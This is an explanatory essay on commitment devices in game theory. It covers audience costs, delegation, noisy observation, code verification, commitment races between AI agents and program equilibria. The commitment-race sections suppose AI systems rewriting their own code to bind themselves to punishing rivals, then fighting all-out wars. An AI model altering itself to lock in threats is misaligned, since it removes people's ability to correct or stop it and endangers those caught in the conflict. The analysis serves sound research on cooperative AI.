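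An audience cost influences a rival only if the rival knows about it. In *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, Takei, Moon and Imada (2026) asked 1,404 Americans about a foreign leader in dispute with the United States over a military base. In some versions, the leader threatened to remove the base by force and then did nothing. Participants who read those versions were 28.6 percentage points less likely to think that the leader's own people would approve. Before they learned how the crisis ended, they were also more likely to expect an attack, by 21.8 points if the country was a democracy and 23.7 if it was a dictatorship. That small difference could be chance, and it does not support the view that democracies make more credible threats because voters can remove a leader who backs down.

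In a study cited by Quek, Marc Trachtenberg examined a dozen great-power crises and found little evidence that audience costs played a crucial part in any of them. Khrushchev does not seem to have taken American domestic politics seriously during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, although Kennedy's speech is supposed to be a model case of audience costs.

Takei and colleagues reply that such studies probably underestimate the effect. A rival who fears that a leader cannot back down may concede before any crisis begins, so historians can study only the crises in which audience costs mattered least. The objection is fair, but it makes the theory hard to refute with historical evidence. The experiments avoid this problem by assigning the threats at random, but they measure how ordinary people judge an imaginary leader. Governments facing a real one may reason differently.

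### A risk that nobody fully controls

Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance can also work when nobody would deliberately carry out the full threat. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) retells his example of two mountaineers roped together. If one threatens to jump, the other need not believe him, because both would die. But if he moves closer to the edge, where he might slip, the other may give in to bring him back.

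Suppose each climber would lose 100 in a fall. The one at the edge wants a concession that is worth 6 to him and would leave his partner 4 worse off. If standing there carries a 5% chance of a fall, each has an expected loss of 5. The climber at the edge may accept that risk to gain 6, while his partner would rather give up 4 than face it.

The climber must not have full control over the danger. If he could stand at the edge with no chance of slipping, his partner could wait. He must also correctly judge how much his partner would lose by conceding. If the partner would lose 7, the partner will hold out, and both will run the risk for nothing.

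### Delegates and secret agreements

A state or a firm can also hand a decision to someone who has different reasons for acting. Schwartz and Horowitz note that US presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated authority to launch nuclear weapons in various circumstances. The idea is that the prospect of retaliation may deter a commander less than it would a president.

Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, analyse delegation with an ultimatum game. A proposer can offer the responder $1 and keep $5, or offer $5 and keep $1. A responder who plays in person accepts $1. If the responder instead hires an agent who earns 50 cents for refusing the $1 offer or accepting the $5 offer, and nothing otherwise, a proposer who has read the contract offers $5. The responder keeps $4.50 after paying the agent.

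If the proposer cannot see the contract, its terms cannot influence the offer. A responder who expects an offer of $1 then does best with an agent who accepts it, and a proposer who understands this offers $1. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, showed that hidden contracts written only to commit a player generally fail to do so. The game has the same Nash equilibrium outcomes as it would without agents.

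A public contract does not deter low offers if the responder and the agent can secretly rewrite it. Suppose the proposer has read the tough contract but still offers $1. If the agent refuses, the agent earns 50 cents and the responder loses 50 cents. The responder can privately offer the agent 75 cents to accept, and keep the other 25 cents. Both do better than if the agent refused, so a proposer who expects them to renegotiate offers only $1.

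Delegation can still be useful. Most contracts have other purposes, such as getting an agent to work hard or sharing risks, and Katz found that terms written for those purposes can commit the agent as a side effect. Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995), in *Competing Vertical Structures*, consider public contracts that can be secretly renegotiated, between employers and agents who know things their employers do not. Announcing such a contract can still have some committing effect, depending partly on whether the agents' actions are strategic complements.

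Koçkesen and Ok point out that a rival can often see that somebody has hired an agent even if the terms are secret. Nobody would pay an agent to accept a dollar they could have accepted themselves, so the hiring suggests that the agent has orders to reject low offers. A proposer who follows this reasoning offers $5, but one who thinks there is more than a one-in-five chance that the agent will accept a low offer still does better by offering $1. The argument also assumes that the responder and the agent cannot renegotiate once play has begun.

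### When rivals see the commitment imperfectly

A commitment device has to meet four conditions. The rival must see it and understand it, its owner must not be able to undo it easily, and only the conduct it is meant to punish should trigger it. Kennedy's speech was easy to see, but Khrushchev may not have understood why it would bind Kennedy. The agent's contract is easy to understand, but its owner can undo it in private.

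Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, asked what happens if the follower occasionally misreads the leader's move. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, works through Bagwell's example. Its payoffs fit a story about two firms, in which the leader builds a large or a small factory and the follower then gives way or competes. The leader's payoff is listed first.

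| | Follower gives way | Follower competes |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader builds large** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader builds small** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If both firms choose at the same moment, the leader builds a small factory because it earns more that way whatever the follower does. The follower competes, and the leader gets 4. If the follower sees the factory before choosing, the leader builds a large one, the follower backs down, and the leader gets 5.

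Suppose the follower relies on a report that is wrong one time in a hundred. If the follower were certain that the leader would build large, it would give way even after a report of a small factory, because it would assume the report was wrong. But then the leader could build small and get 6, so the follower cannot be certain of a large factory. In the only equilibrium where neither firm randomises, the leader builds small and the follower competes whatever the report says. Bagwell concluded that even slight noise eliminates the advantage of moving first.

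van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this conclusion depends on leaving out mixed strategies. In the example, the leader can build large 99% of the time. A report of a small factory is then as likely to be false as true, and the follower responds to it by giving way 49% of the time. Neither firm can gain by changing its strategy, and the leader averages 4.99. Turocy's calculations show that an equilibrium of this kind exists as long as the report is right at least three-quarters of the time.

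Van Damme and Hurkens give a theory of which of the two equilibria to expect, and it favours the leader. But Schlag and Oechsler, in *Loss of Commitment?*, compared several processes by which players might learn and found that all but one could end with the leader's advantage gone.

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, had students play a similar game with a new partner in each round. When 1% of reports were wrong, 19 of 20 leaders made the committing move by the fifth round. When 10% were wrong, only 7 of 20 made it at first, but 14 did by the fifth round. In a longer session with the same error rate, 9 of 11 made it by the end. The followers mostly believed the reports. After a report of the committing move, they chose the reply that Bagwell's equilibrium predicts in only 16 of 212 cases, and the leaders learned that they could rely on followers believing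 the reports.

A similar problem arises if the follower must pay to observe the leader's move. A follower who is sure what the leader has done will not pay to check, so the leader has no reason to keep the commitment. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games even a small cost of observation makes the equilibrium payoffs the same as if the follower could see nothing, though commitment regains its value when players are less than perfectly rational. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, finds an exception in contests where the follower can pay for a more precise signal, where one equilibrium preserves the full value of commitment.

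Noise does less damage in Chicken, because Row still wants to press on once Column yields. But it brings back the equilibrium in which Row yields. If Column is convinced that Row will yield, Column can dismiss a report of the missing steering wheel as a mistake and press on, so Row should keep the wheel if Row expects this.

### Checking that published code is the code that runs

Suppose a company publishes a bargaining program that refuses any offer below $5. A rival can read the code to learn what the program would do, but also needs to know whether that program will receive the offer and whether the company will replace it when a low offer arrives. Replacing a program is even easier than renegotiating with a human agent, because the company does not have to compensate the program for a lost fee.

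Several methods can help with the first problem. One is a reproducible build, in which the developer publishes the source code with exact instructions for turning it into a working program, so that anyone can check that the result matches the developer's file bit for bit. A match shows that the file corresponds to the published code, but not that the company is running that file.

Remote attestation addresses this gap. A processor with a built-in secret key measures the software as it loads and signs the measurement, which a rival can remotely compare with the published file. The rival has to trust the processor's manufacturer and the security of the machine, and researchers have extracted such keys from commercial processors. Even if one machine's report is accurate, another machine could be making the real decisions.

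A cryptographic proof can show that an output came from a program its owner fixed in advance, without the rival having to trust the owner's hardware. Zero-knowledge proofs do this while keeping the program, or some of its inputs, secret. For instance, a state could fix a secret threshold in advance and later prove that it had applied that threshold. Hammond and colleagues list privacy-preserving monitoring, which such proofs can provide, among the possible remedies for commitment problems. But producing a proof takes far more computing than running the program, which is a serious obstacle for large AI models. A proof also covers only the run it describes and does not show that the inputs were true.

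Human auditors can examine what these technical checks miss, such as who holds the passwords and whether staff can override the system. But the rival has to trust the auditors, and their findings may be out of date as soon as somebody changes the system.

These checks reveal little about how a program will behave when it is a neural network. Anyone could download KataGo and confirm which version they had, but they could not learn from this that it would lose to an opponent who built a ring. A rival can likewise be certain which network it faces without knowing what the network will do in a new kind of crisis.

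The second problem is harder, because none of these methods stops the owner from installing a different program later. At best, they let a rival notice the change. A company that publishes a policy but keeps the right to revise it, as AI developers do, has not even promised to keep it unchanged. Owners can bind themselves more firmly by storing a program in hardware that they cannot update, or by giving a third party control over changes. They can also put a deposit into a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain across many independent computers and that its author cannot alter alone unless the code allows it. The contract can confiscate the deposit automatically, but it relies on outside reports of what has happened, and it cannot force anyone to carry out a physical action such as sending a navy to sea.

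The deposit has to be larger if a breach may go unnoticed. In Chicken, a deposit of just over 7 was enough to make Row press, provided that Row was certain to lose it after yielding. If a check detects only half of all breaches, the deposit must exceed 14.

### What happens after an error

A device that prevents its owner from backing down out of fear also prevents the owner from backing down after a mistake. Suppose a state suffers an attack in one crisis out of ten and loses 10 each time, for an average loss of 1 per crisis. An automatic retaliation system would deter all these attacks, but any false alarm would start a war in which the state would lose 100. If false alarms occur in more than one crisis in a hundred, the state is better off without the system.

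Hammond and colleagues list mistaken commitments as a risk from AI agents, and keeping humans in the loop as one remedy. Even the Soviet Union's semi-automatic Perimeter system left the final decision to retaliate to an officer in a bunker. But someone who can cancel a mistaken retaliation can usually cancel a justified one too, so a human veto restores some of the doubt that the device was supposed to remove.

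The larger the punishment, the less certain it has to be to deter an attack. Suppose an attacker gains 4 from an attack that goes unpunished and loses 20 if the victim retaliates. The attack is worthwhile only if the chance of retaliation is below one in six, so the threat would still deter if a human cancelled four out of five justified retaliations. If the attacker would lose only 1, the chance of retaliation would have to be above four in five, which leaves little room for a human veto. A device that nobody can stop is therefore least necessary for the most destructive threats, which are also the ones where an error would do the most harm.

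## Incompatible commitments and the race to commit first

A machine that retaliates automatically can deter only a rival that is still free to hold back. If the rival has installed one too, the two machines can start a war that neither side wanted. Schelling knew that bargainers who commit at the same time can end up with no deal. Two economic models explain why rational bargainers may use such devices despite the danger.

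### When both sides claim everything

*A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (Crawford, 1982) first formalized Schelling's argument. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) sets out a version in which two players divide a pie in two stages. They first announce their demands simultaneously. If the demands are compatible, each player gets what it asked for, and they share anything left over. If not, each player privately learns how much it would lose by backing down. The two then choose, again simultaneously, whether to stick to their demands or accept the other's offer. If both stick, both get nothing.

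In Dutta's model, a player who backs down loses more than the whole pie with probability q, and otherwise loses nothing by backing down. When the players make their demands, they know q but not their own penalty for backing down, so each can gamble on being stuck while the other is free to concede. Dutta shows that for any q between 0 and 1 there is an equilibrium in which the players lose the pie with probability q². If q is below 1/2, every equilibrium carries some risk of losing it.

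Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008), in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, let players attempt a commitment at a small cost. The attempt holds with probability q, whatever the player demands. For example, take a pie worth 10, which two uncommitted players would split evenly. If Column tries to commit to taking all 10, Row can expect

- from staying flexible: 5(1 − q), because Row gets nothing if Column's attempt holds
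- from also claiming 10: 10q(1 − q) + 5(1 − q)² = 5(1 − q)(1 + q)

Claiming 10 is better by 5q(1 − q), which is positive unless q is 0 or 1. Row therefore claims everything too, provided the attempt costs less than this. A clash is no worse for Row than giving in to a demand for the whole pie, since Row gets nothing either way. If q is 0.9, the players lose the pie 81% of the time, and each averages 0.95 instead of 5, before subtracting the cost of the attempt.

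A seemingly safer commitment to 5 never earns a player more than staying flexible, whatever the other player does, so a player who must give up even a little to commit will stay flexible. The other player can then claim 10. Ellingsen and Miettinen find that when attempts to commit can fail, only one outcome survives the repeated removal of inferior strategies, and in it the players clash with probability q². When attempts never fail, three outcomes survive. In two of them one player or the other takes everything, and in the third there is a high probability of conflict.

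Dutta argues that this bleak result depends on fixing the chance that a commitment holds. In Dutta's model, both players learn both costs almost exactly before they decide whether to back down, and the costs can take any value from zero to more than the whole pie. A greedier demand gives the rival less reason to concede, so the rival backs down less often. If both players face the same uncertain cost, the one who asked for less tends to get its way, so each wants to ask for less than the other, and they never end in disagreement.

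Dutta's example is a dispute in India in 2011, when the activist Anna Hazare and the government made incompatible public demands about an anti-corruption bill. Nobody knew beforehand which side the public would support. Rallies and opinion polls soon showed that Hazare had more to lose by backing down, and the government gave way. Programs are less likely to escape a deadlock this way. A politician may find it harder to hold out for an outrageous demand than for a reasonable one, but a program can be written to hold out for either equally firmly.

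The danger also depends on how many parties have to agree. Miettinen and Vanberg (2020), in *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, extend the model to larger groups, with the European Union and the World Trade Organization in mind. If a deal needs everyone's consent, commitments can delay it, and the delays grow with the number of parties. If the deal can go ahead when one member refuses, there is no delay, because a party that demands too much risks being left out.

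Another version of *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* adds that efficient outcomes are possible under unanimity only if commitments are likely enough to hold and the group is small enough. More reliable commitments can also help two players. If Column has attempted a commitment to 5, Row gains by attempting to claim 10 only if q is below 1/2. Above 1/2, Row is too likely to face a commitment that holds and lose the 5 Column was leaving.

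### Attempting a commitment blind in Chicken

In Chicken, giving in is much better than a collision, so answering one commitment with another is more dangerous. If one driver commits first and the other sees it, the first gets 3 and the other gets 1. Suppose instead that each driver must decide whether to try to commit to press without knowing what the other is doing. Each attempt succeeds with probability q. An uncommitted driver yields to a committed one, two committed drivers collide, and if neither attempt succeeds, the drivers play the mixed equilibrium, worth 1.875 to each.

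If Column attempts a commitment, Row's own attempt makes a difference only when it succeeds. There are then two possibilities.

- Column's attempt has also succeeded, with probability q. Row gets −6 instead of 1, a loss of 7.
- Column's attempt has failed, with probability 1 − q. Row gets 3 instead of 1.875, a gain of 1.125.

Row's attempt therefore pays only if 1.125(1 − q) is greater than 7q. This requires q to be below 1.125/8.125, or about 0.14.

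| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Each driver's payoff if both attempt | Payoffs if only one attempts (that driver, the other) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.82 | 1.99, 1.79 |
| 50% | −0.03 | 2.44, 1.44 |
| 90% | −4.48 | 2.89, 1.09 |

With a poor device, both drivers make the attempt, because each gains from it whatever the other does. At 10%, they end up with slightly less than the 1.875 they would get without such devices. With a better device, deciding whether to make the attempt is itself a game of Chicken, in which each driver wants to make it only if the other will not.

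A reliable device therefore discourages a driver who expects the other to use one. But it doesn't determine which of them should hold back, and a wrong guess does much more harm. If the drivers have no way to settle this, they can randomise. In that equilibrium, each tries to commit just often enough to have a 13.8% chance of ending up committed, however good the device is. Perfect devices lead them to try less often, but both still end up committed in about 2% of meetings, and each gets an average payoff of about 1.75, which is less than they would get without the devices.

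### What people do in the laboratory

In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025), 288 students in Jena played 16 rounds of an ultimatum game over 12 euros, with a new partner each round. If a pair failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In some sessions, the responder could first make a binding commitment to reject anything below a chosen amount. In others, both players could make a binding commitment to a minimum share, each without knowing the other's choice.

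Responders who could commit demanded about 6.4 euros on average, and their most common demand was an equal split. A selfish responder should have demanded 10 euros, leaving the proposer only the 2 euros they would get anyway after a refusal. When both players could commit, nearly all commitments in the final rounds were for 5 or 6 euros, and almost every pair reached agreement. In those rounds, agreement was about 21 percentage points more likely when only responders could commit than in the ordinary ultimatum game, and 26 points more likely when both players could.

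These results count against the idea that conflict is inevitable when both sides can commit. But the students had an obvious standard to converge on and many rounds to find it. Their commitments also could not fail, whereas Ellingsen and Miettinen predict the worst outcome when attempts to commit sometimes fail.

Chlaß and Miettinen also describe a 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which responders chose both a minimum offer and the penalty they would face for backing down from it. Many chose a penalty too low to bind them, although proposers conceded more to responders who were bound. Responders who learned of the proposer's commitment before making their own behaved no differently. People may be less ready to give in to a rival's commitment than the standard theory assumes.

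### Why ignorance can be an advantage

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argued that agents that are ready to give in to a rival's commitment can end up racing to commit first. The argument applies to agents that judge an action only by its expected consequences, regardless of how their options came about. Kokotajlo describes them as both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who is likely to give in without retaliating but also adapt to whatever incentives others create for them. When two of them meet, the one that commits first can largely control what the other does.

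Committing earlier gives an agent no advantage in itself, just as removing the steering wheel in secret gives a driver none. The advantage depends on whether the rival learns of the commitment before making its own.

Learning about a rival can therefore weaken an agent's position, although free information cannot hurt in a decision that involves nobody else. A flexible Row gets only 1, because Column commits, expecting Row to find out and yield. If Column knows that Row has committed to pressing without looking, Column yields and Row gets 3.

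Row therefore has a reason to commit while ignorant, although an ignorant agent is more likely to choose a bad commitment. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to claim most of a pot of money or let it grow. Both can do better by letting it grow, but each wants to claim it one turn before the other, so if both reason this way, the first player claims it immediately. Agents would likewise do better as a group if they all learned more before committing, but each gains by committing a little sooner than the rest.

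Kokotajlo argues that the danger isn't exaggerated just because threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people. An AI system could bind itself permanently by altering its own code, and could prove the commitment more easily than a person could. Some systems may also be hard to retaliate against, and so have less reason to avoid making threats. The point about proof is the weakest of the three, since a rival who has read a program still has to check that this program is the one making the decisions. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless from then on, and was later glad that humans can't bind themselves permanently to such a resolution.

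### Two ideas of a fair share

Two agents can end up in conflict even if neither wants more than its fair share. In an example from *The Commitment Races problem*, two AI systems think about game theory for a while, and each then alters itself to resist bullies and punish them heavily. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution would give, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Many years later they meet, and their commitments lock them into all-out war.

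The Nash solution is the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained from any agreement. To see how they can differ, suppose systems A and B can share 10 units of computing time if they agree, and get nothing otherwise. Each unit is worth 1 to the system that uses it, but B has no use for more than 5.

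| Standard | A's share | B's share | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 5 | 5 | 5 × 5 is the largest possible product |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 6.67 | 3.33 | Each gets two-thirds of its maximum (10 for A, 5 for B) |

If A treats the second division as fair and B treats the first as fair, A demands 6.67 units and B demands 5. Their demands exceed the available time by 1.67 units, and each system punishes the other, treating the punishment as self-defence. The students in Jena avoided this because almost all of them settled on an equal split of the money.

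More thought might not lead the two systems to agree, because each standard has respectable arguments behind it and other standards exist. In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, Dutta arrives at another standard, the Kalai solution, which keeps the two sides' gains in a fixed proportion.

Yudkowsky's compromise for the ultimatum game would make the dispute less destructive. B could accept A's demand for 6.67 slightly less than 75% of the time. A would then average just under 5, the share that B thinks is fair, and B would average just under 2.5. Yudkowsky has argued on these grounds that commitment races occur only between agents that react foolishly to a rival who seems committed. He says a sensible agent neither gives in completely nor fights all-out, and a rival can't avoid its policy by committing earlier.

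DiGiovanni's objection applies here too, because the policy deters A only if A considers it before committing. If A has already committed because it expects most agents to give in, both still lose the computing time in about a quarter of cases.

If a fraction r of drivers in Chicken yield to a committed rival and the rest press on regardless, committing to press on brings an average of 9r − 6, the same as pressing on against a driver who might not be rational. This is more than the 1.875 available without a commitment only if r is above 87.5%, so nobody who understands the odds will commit if more than one driver in eight is known to resist. Kokotajlo has since given weight to a similar point, and expects advanced AI systems to handle these conflicts better than people do, but still treats the danger as a high priority.

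### Updateless agents and the race

An updateless agent acts on the policy that looked best before it took account of its observations. Kokotajlo argues that becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, and that agents have a strong incentive to do it as soon as possible. They may therefore race to become updateless, even though an agent that is already updateless can study its rivals without weakening its position and will not yield to news of a rival's commitment unless its policy already provided for that.

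Martín Soto made a fuller case in 2024 that updatelessness does not solve the problem. An updateless agent's policy is only as good as its prior, the beliefs it starts with. If the prior leaves out something important, the agent may commit to a policy it would have rejected had it learned more first. This is especially likely when it deals with other complex agents, whose behaviour is hard to foresee. Soto concludes that agents face a basic trade-off between bargaining power and the freedom to adapt. How an agent should balance the two depends on its prior, and different agents may have different priors.

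The 87.5% threshold in Chicken shows how much can depend on those first beliefs. If two updateless drivers both start by believing that 90% of others yield to a commitment, each expects a payoff of 2.1 from always pressing and adopts that policy. When they meet, they collide, even if each sees that the other will not yield. If both had started at 85%, neither would have adopted the policy. An agent that has not yet met any rivals can hardly know which figure is right.

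Soto accepts that updateless agents can sometimes coordinate, for instance when each starts out confident enough that the others will do their part. One reader proposed designing agents so that their rivals generally gain by learning about them. Such an agent would reward rivals who cooperate on a fair outcome, and would sometimes press on against a driver committed to pressing on, so that drivers do not gain by committing. Soto replied that the rival might also have a policy of punishing agents whose idea of fairness is too far from its own. The two would then be in the same position as the AI systems with different bargaining solutions.

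### Whether more capable systems could avoid the race

In April 2025, an online post claimed that a superintelligent system could solve the problem easily. There is no real time pressure, according to the post, because an agent can think as long as it likes about what to commit to, provided it does not examine its rival's commitment first. Each side would avoid looking, choose a demand close to an even split, and attach a penalty that grows with the size of any overlap between the demands.

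In the post's example, each side commits to taking 51% of a pie. Each reduces the other's share to 49%, and then destroys a further half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. A share x therefore has to satisfy

x = 49 − 0.5(51 − x)

which gives 47%. An overlap of two points costs the pair six points of the pie, but does not lead to all-out war.

The author lost confidence in this solution within days. One worry was that an agent might have to imagine its rival accurately enough to be influenced by that rival before it could choose a commitment. The author gave the solution a 75% chance of working, then found a possibly fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its policy and yield to any rival that had made itself immovable before it could have known about the exception. This would spare the agent some collisions without encouraging anyone to become immovable.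 But if many agents reason this way, those that committed early and in ignorance do best, which again gives agents a reason to race to commit first.

The graduated penalty is still useful when two demands overlap slightly, but intelligence alone may not prevent larger clashes. A system could be excellent at science and engineering without ever having faced a rival that could read its rule. Its developers might also have fixed its bargaining policy before it was capable enough to find a better one. Kokotajlo suggests that AI systems could put off thinking in detail about what hostile rivals might commit to until they work out a good way to bargain. This would help if they adopted the precaution early enough and their rivals did not use the delay to commit first.

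### Waiting periods and expiry dates

A compulsory delay could give agents time to discover that their commitments conflict before they become binding. Under one proposed protocol, agents must register their commitments with a shared authority, such as a blockchain or an international body, which records when each commitment arrives. A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed period, and the agent who made it can withdraw it before then.

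The owner submits this final decision sealed, and the authority can open it only after the period ends. If agents could reveal their decisions sooner, they would race to announce that they would not withdraw. The agent that registered later may make its decision depend on the earlier agent's decision, but not vice versa.

Suppose Row registers a commitment to press at the bridge, and Column registers the same commitment one second later without having seen Row's. If the commitments took effect immediately, both drivers would get −6. With a one-minute delay, Column notices the clash and submits a sealed decision to withdraw unless Row does. Row decides not to withdraw, so Row gets 3 and Column gets 1. A further rule lets the drivers replace this hurried result with one they both prefer, such as Column paying Row to stop.

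The protocol still rewards speed, because the driver who registers first gets the better outcome. It is meant to confine the race to the opening moment and make the loser's position tolerable. Column could also refuse to withdraw, hoping to frighten Row or to earn a reputation for ruthlessness. The hardest part is getting everyone to use the authority, since an agent that can bind itself elsewhere can avoid the delay. Even within the system, an agent could hand its final decision to a trusted intermediary and publicly announce what it told the intermediary to submit.

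A waiting period helps only if the parties discover before it ends that their commitments conflict. The two AI systems with different ideas of fairness made their commitments years before they met, so a waiting period of a minute or a month would have made no difference. They would have needed commitments that could lapse later.

Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014), in *Tough negotiations*, study commitments that wear off at random. The bargainers start with incompatible demands and hold out until one commitment lapses, when they can agree. The terms are more equal when commitments wear off faster. If the two AI systems' commitments wore off this way, their war would be temporary instead of permanent, but even a short war could destroy more than the 1.67 units of computing time in dispute.

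## Programs that read each other before they act

Commitment races arise because agents bind themselves before they know what their rivals will do. In the limiting case of a readable policy, each side writes its whole decision rule as a computer program, and each program receives the other's code before it chooses an action. The owners still submit their programs without seeing each other's, but each program can respond to whatever it finds in the other's code.

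Tennenholtz (2004) studied games of this kind in *Program Equilibrium*. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium among programs, so neither player can get more by submitting a different program while the other's stays the same.

Rules that respond to each other's *actions* can contradict each other. If Row will do the same as Column and Column will do the opposite of Row, no pair of actions satisfies both rules. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, give the example of two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. The programs in Tennenholtz's game avoid this problem because they respond to the text of the rival program, which cannot change once play begins. (The theory takes for granted that this text is the code that will actually run.)

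Most work on program games uses the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player can cooperate or defect.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Only two payoffs differ from those in Chicken at the bridge. Someone who cooperates with a defector gets −1, while a driver who yields to a presser gets 1. Mutual defection brings each player 0, while a collision brings −6. Defecting is therefore the best response to either action, and mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

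### Cooperating only with exact copies

Tennenholtz's solution is a program that cooperates if the rival program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. When both players submit this program, both copies cooperate and each player gets 2. If Column switches to any other program, Row's program defects and Column gets at most 0, so Column has no reason to switch.

Two programs can cooperate in equilibrium if each cooperates only when the other's code is identical to its own. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call such equilibria "very brittle". One extra space in either program makes both defect. Two programmers who had the same idea but worked separately would almost certainly fail to cooperate.

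*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a more tolerant program. With a small probability, such as 5%, it cooperates without simulating the rival. Otherwise it simulates how the rival's program would play against it and makes the same move. When two of these programs meet, each simulation starts another until one program cooperates without simulating, which takes about 20 steps on average. Every other program in the chain then copies that cooperation. A rival that always defects gets an average payoff of only 0.15, because the program cooperates with it only one time in 20. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

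### Cooperating only on proof

Another approach is to look for a mathematical proof of what the rival will do. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, analyse a program called DUPOC, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". It works as follows:

1. It reads the rival's code.
2. It goes through every possible text up to some maximum length, checking whether any of them is a valid proof that the rival will cooperate with it.
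3. If it finds a proof, it cooperates. If it reaches the limit without finding one, it defects.

A valid proof has a true conclusion, so DUPOC never cooperates with a rival that defects. It can cooperate with programs that look nothing like it, even ones written in another programming language, if their cooperation is easy enough to prove.

Two DUPOC programs cooperate when they meet, provided that the length limit is large enough. This outcome is harder to predict, because each program seems to need a proof that the other finds a proof that the first finds a proof, and so on forever. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, about 95% guessed that both programs would defect.

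The explanation is Löb's theorem, a result in logic. Roughly, if one can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, then the statement has a proof. "These two programs will cooperate" is such a statement, because the code shows that a short enough proof of it would make both programs cooperate. The argument avoids an endless regress by using the self-referring sentence "If this sentence has a proof, both programs will cooperate."

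1. Suppose the sentence has a proof. Then the programs can establish both the sentence and the fact that it has a proof, and the two together prove that the programs will cooperate.
2. Programs that find a proof of cooperation cooperate. So if the sentence has a proof, both programs will cooperate.
3. This is exactly what the sentence states, so steps 1 and 2 have proved it.
4. Since the sentence has a proof, both programs will cooperate. The whole argument is finite, so each program can find it.

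Critch and colleagues suggest that human institutions could do something similar. Suppose two organisations have inspected each other's policies and staff, and each is disposed to cooperate once it knows that the other will. They could sign a statement predicting that both will cooperate. Reading it would lead both to cooperate, so the prediction would come true even though the statement is not a contract and nobody has to enforce it.

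The same logic can produce conflict. A program called CUPOD cooperates unless it finds a proof that its rival will defect. Two CUPOD programs defect against each other, even though CUPOD sounds more trusting than DUPOC, because a proof that both will defect would cause both to defect.

Critch and colleagues left open what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, settled the question for one precisely defined proof system and checked the result in the proof-checking language Lean. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, and turns every proof into an equally long proof about the swapped actions. The two programs must therefore choose opposite actions. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so it must defect and get 3, while CUPOD, which cooperates by default,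 gets −1.

Duclaux and colleagues could not determine the outcome of every pairing, even though they had the full code of both programs. In some cases, DUPOC cooperates only if it can prove, within its length limit, that another program's search will fail. Whether such a short proof exists is an open problem in logic. A rival can therefore read all of a deterministic rule and still be unable to predict what it will do.

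### What mutual reading can sustain

Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is a special case of a broader result. Each player in a game has a floor, which is the highest payoff it can get when the other player tries to keep that payoff low. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the floor is 0, because the other player can defect. In Chicken, it is 1, because the worst Column can do to Row is press every time, and Row can then get 1 by yielding.

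Tennenholtz showed that program equilibria can sustain any pair of payoffs that gives each player at least its floor, if the players can reach it by randomising independently. Kalai and colleagues removed that restriction with a somewhat different model of conditional commitments. In any two-player game with a finite number of actions, their equilibria can produce any average of the game's outcomes that gives each player at least its floor. Economists call such results "folk theorems", after a similar one for repeated games. In those games, players can punish a betrayal in later rounds, whereas here the punishment is part of the commitment itself.

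In Kalai and colleagues' proof, each player submits a joint plan, a random number and a fallback action. If the two plans match, the commitment devices combine the random numbers into a lottery that neither player can rig, and use it to carry out the plan. If the plans differ, each device plays its fallback, which limits the other player to the payoff that player can guarantee itself.

A lottery can settle a dispute over something indivisible, such as custody of a child. Each parent puts the number 1 or 2 in a sealed envelope. If the numbers match, the first parent gets custody, and otherwise the second does. A parent who chooses at random has an even chance of getting custody, whatever the other chooses.

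Mutual yielding is not an equilibrium of ordinary Chicken, but the theorem shows that it becomes one if both drivers at the bridge submit programs that yield to exact copies of themselves and press against everything else. A driver who switches to another program then gets at most 1. However, the theorem also applies to every other outcome worth at least 1 to each driver, so it doesn't single out mutual yielding.

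| Row gets | Column gets | Row's program | Column's program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | Yields to exact copies, presses against all others | The same |
| 3 | 1 | Presses against everything, whether or not it yields | Always yields |
| 2.9 | 1.1 | Yields one time in ten to a program that always yields to it, presses against all others | Always yields to Row's program, presses against all others |
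| 1.11 | 1.11 | Joins exact copies in a lottery to collide one time in nine and otherwise yield, presses against all others | The same |

In the last row, both drivers lose under a plan that neither can abandon unilaterally. Row enforces its demand in the two rows above by being ready to collide with any program that does not give way.

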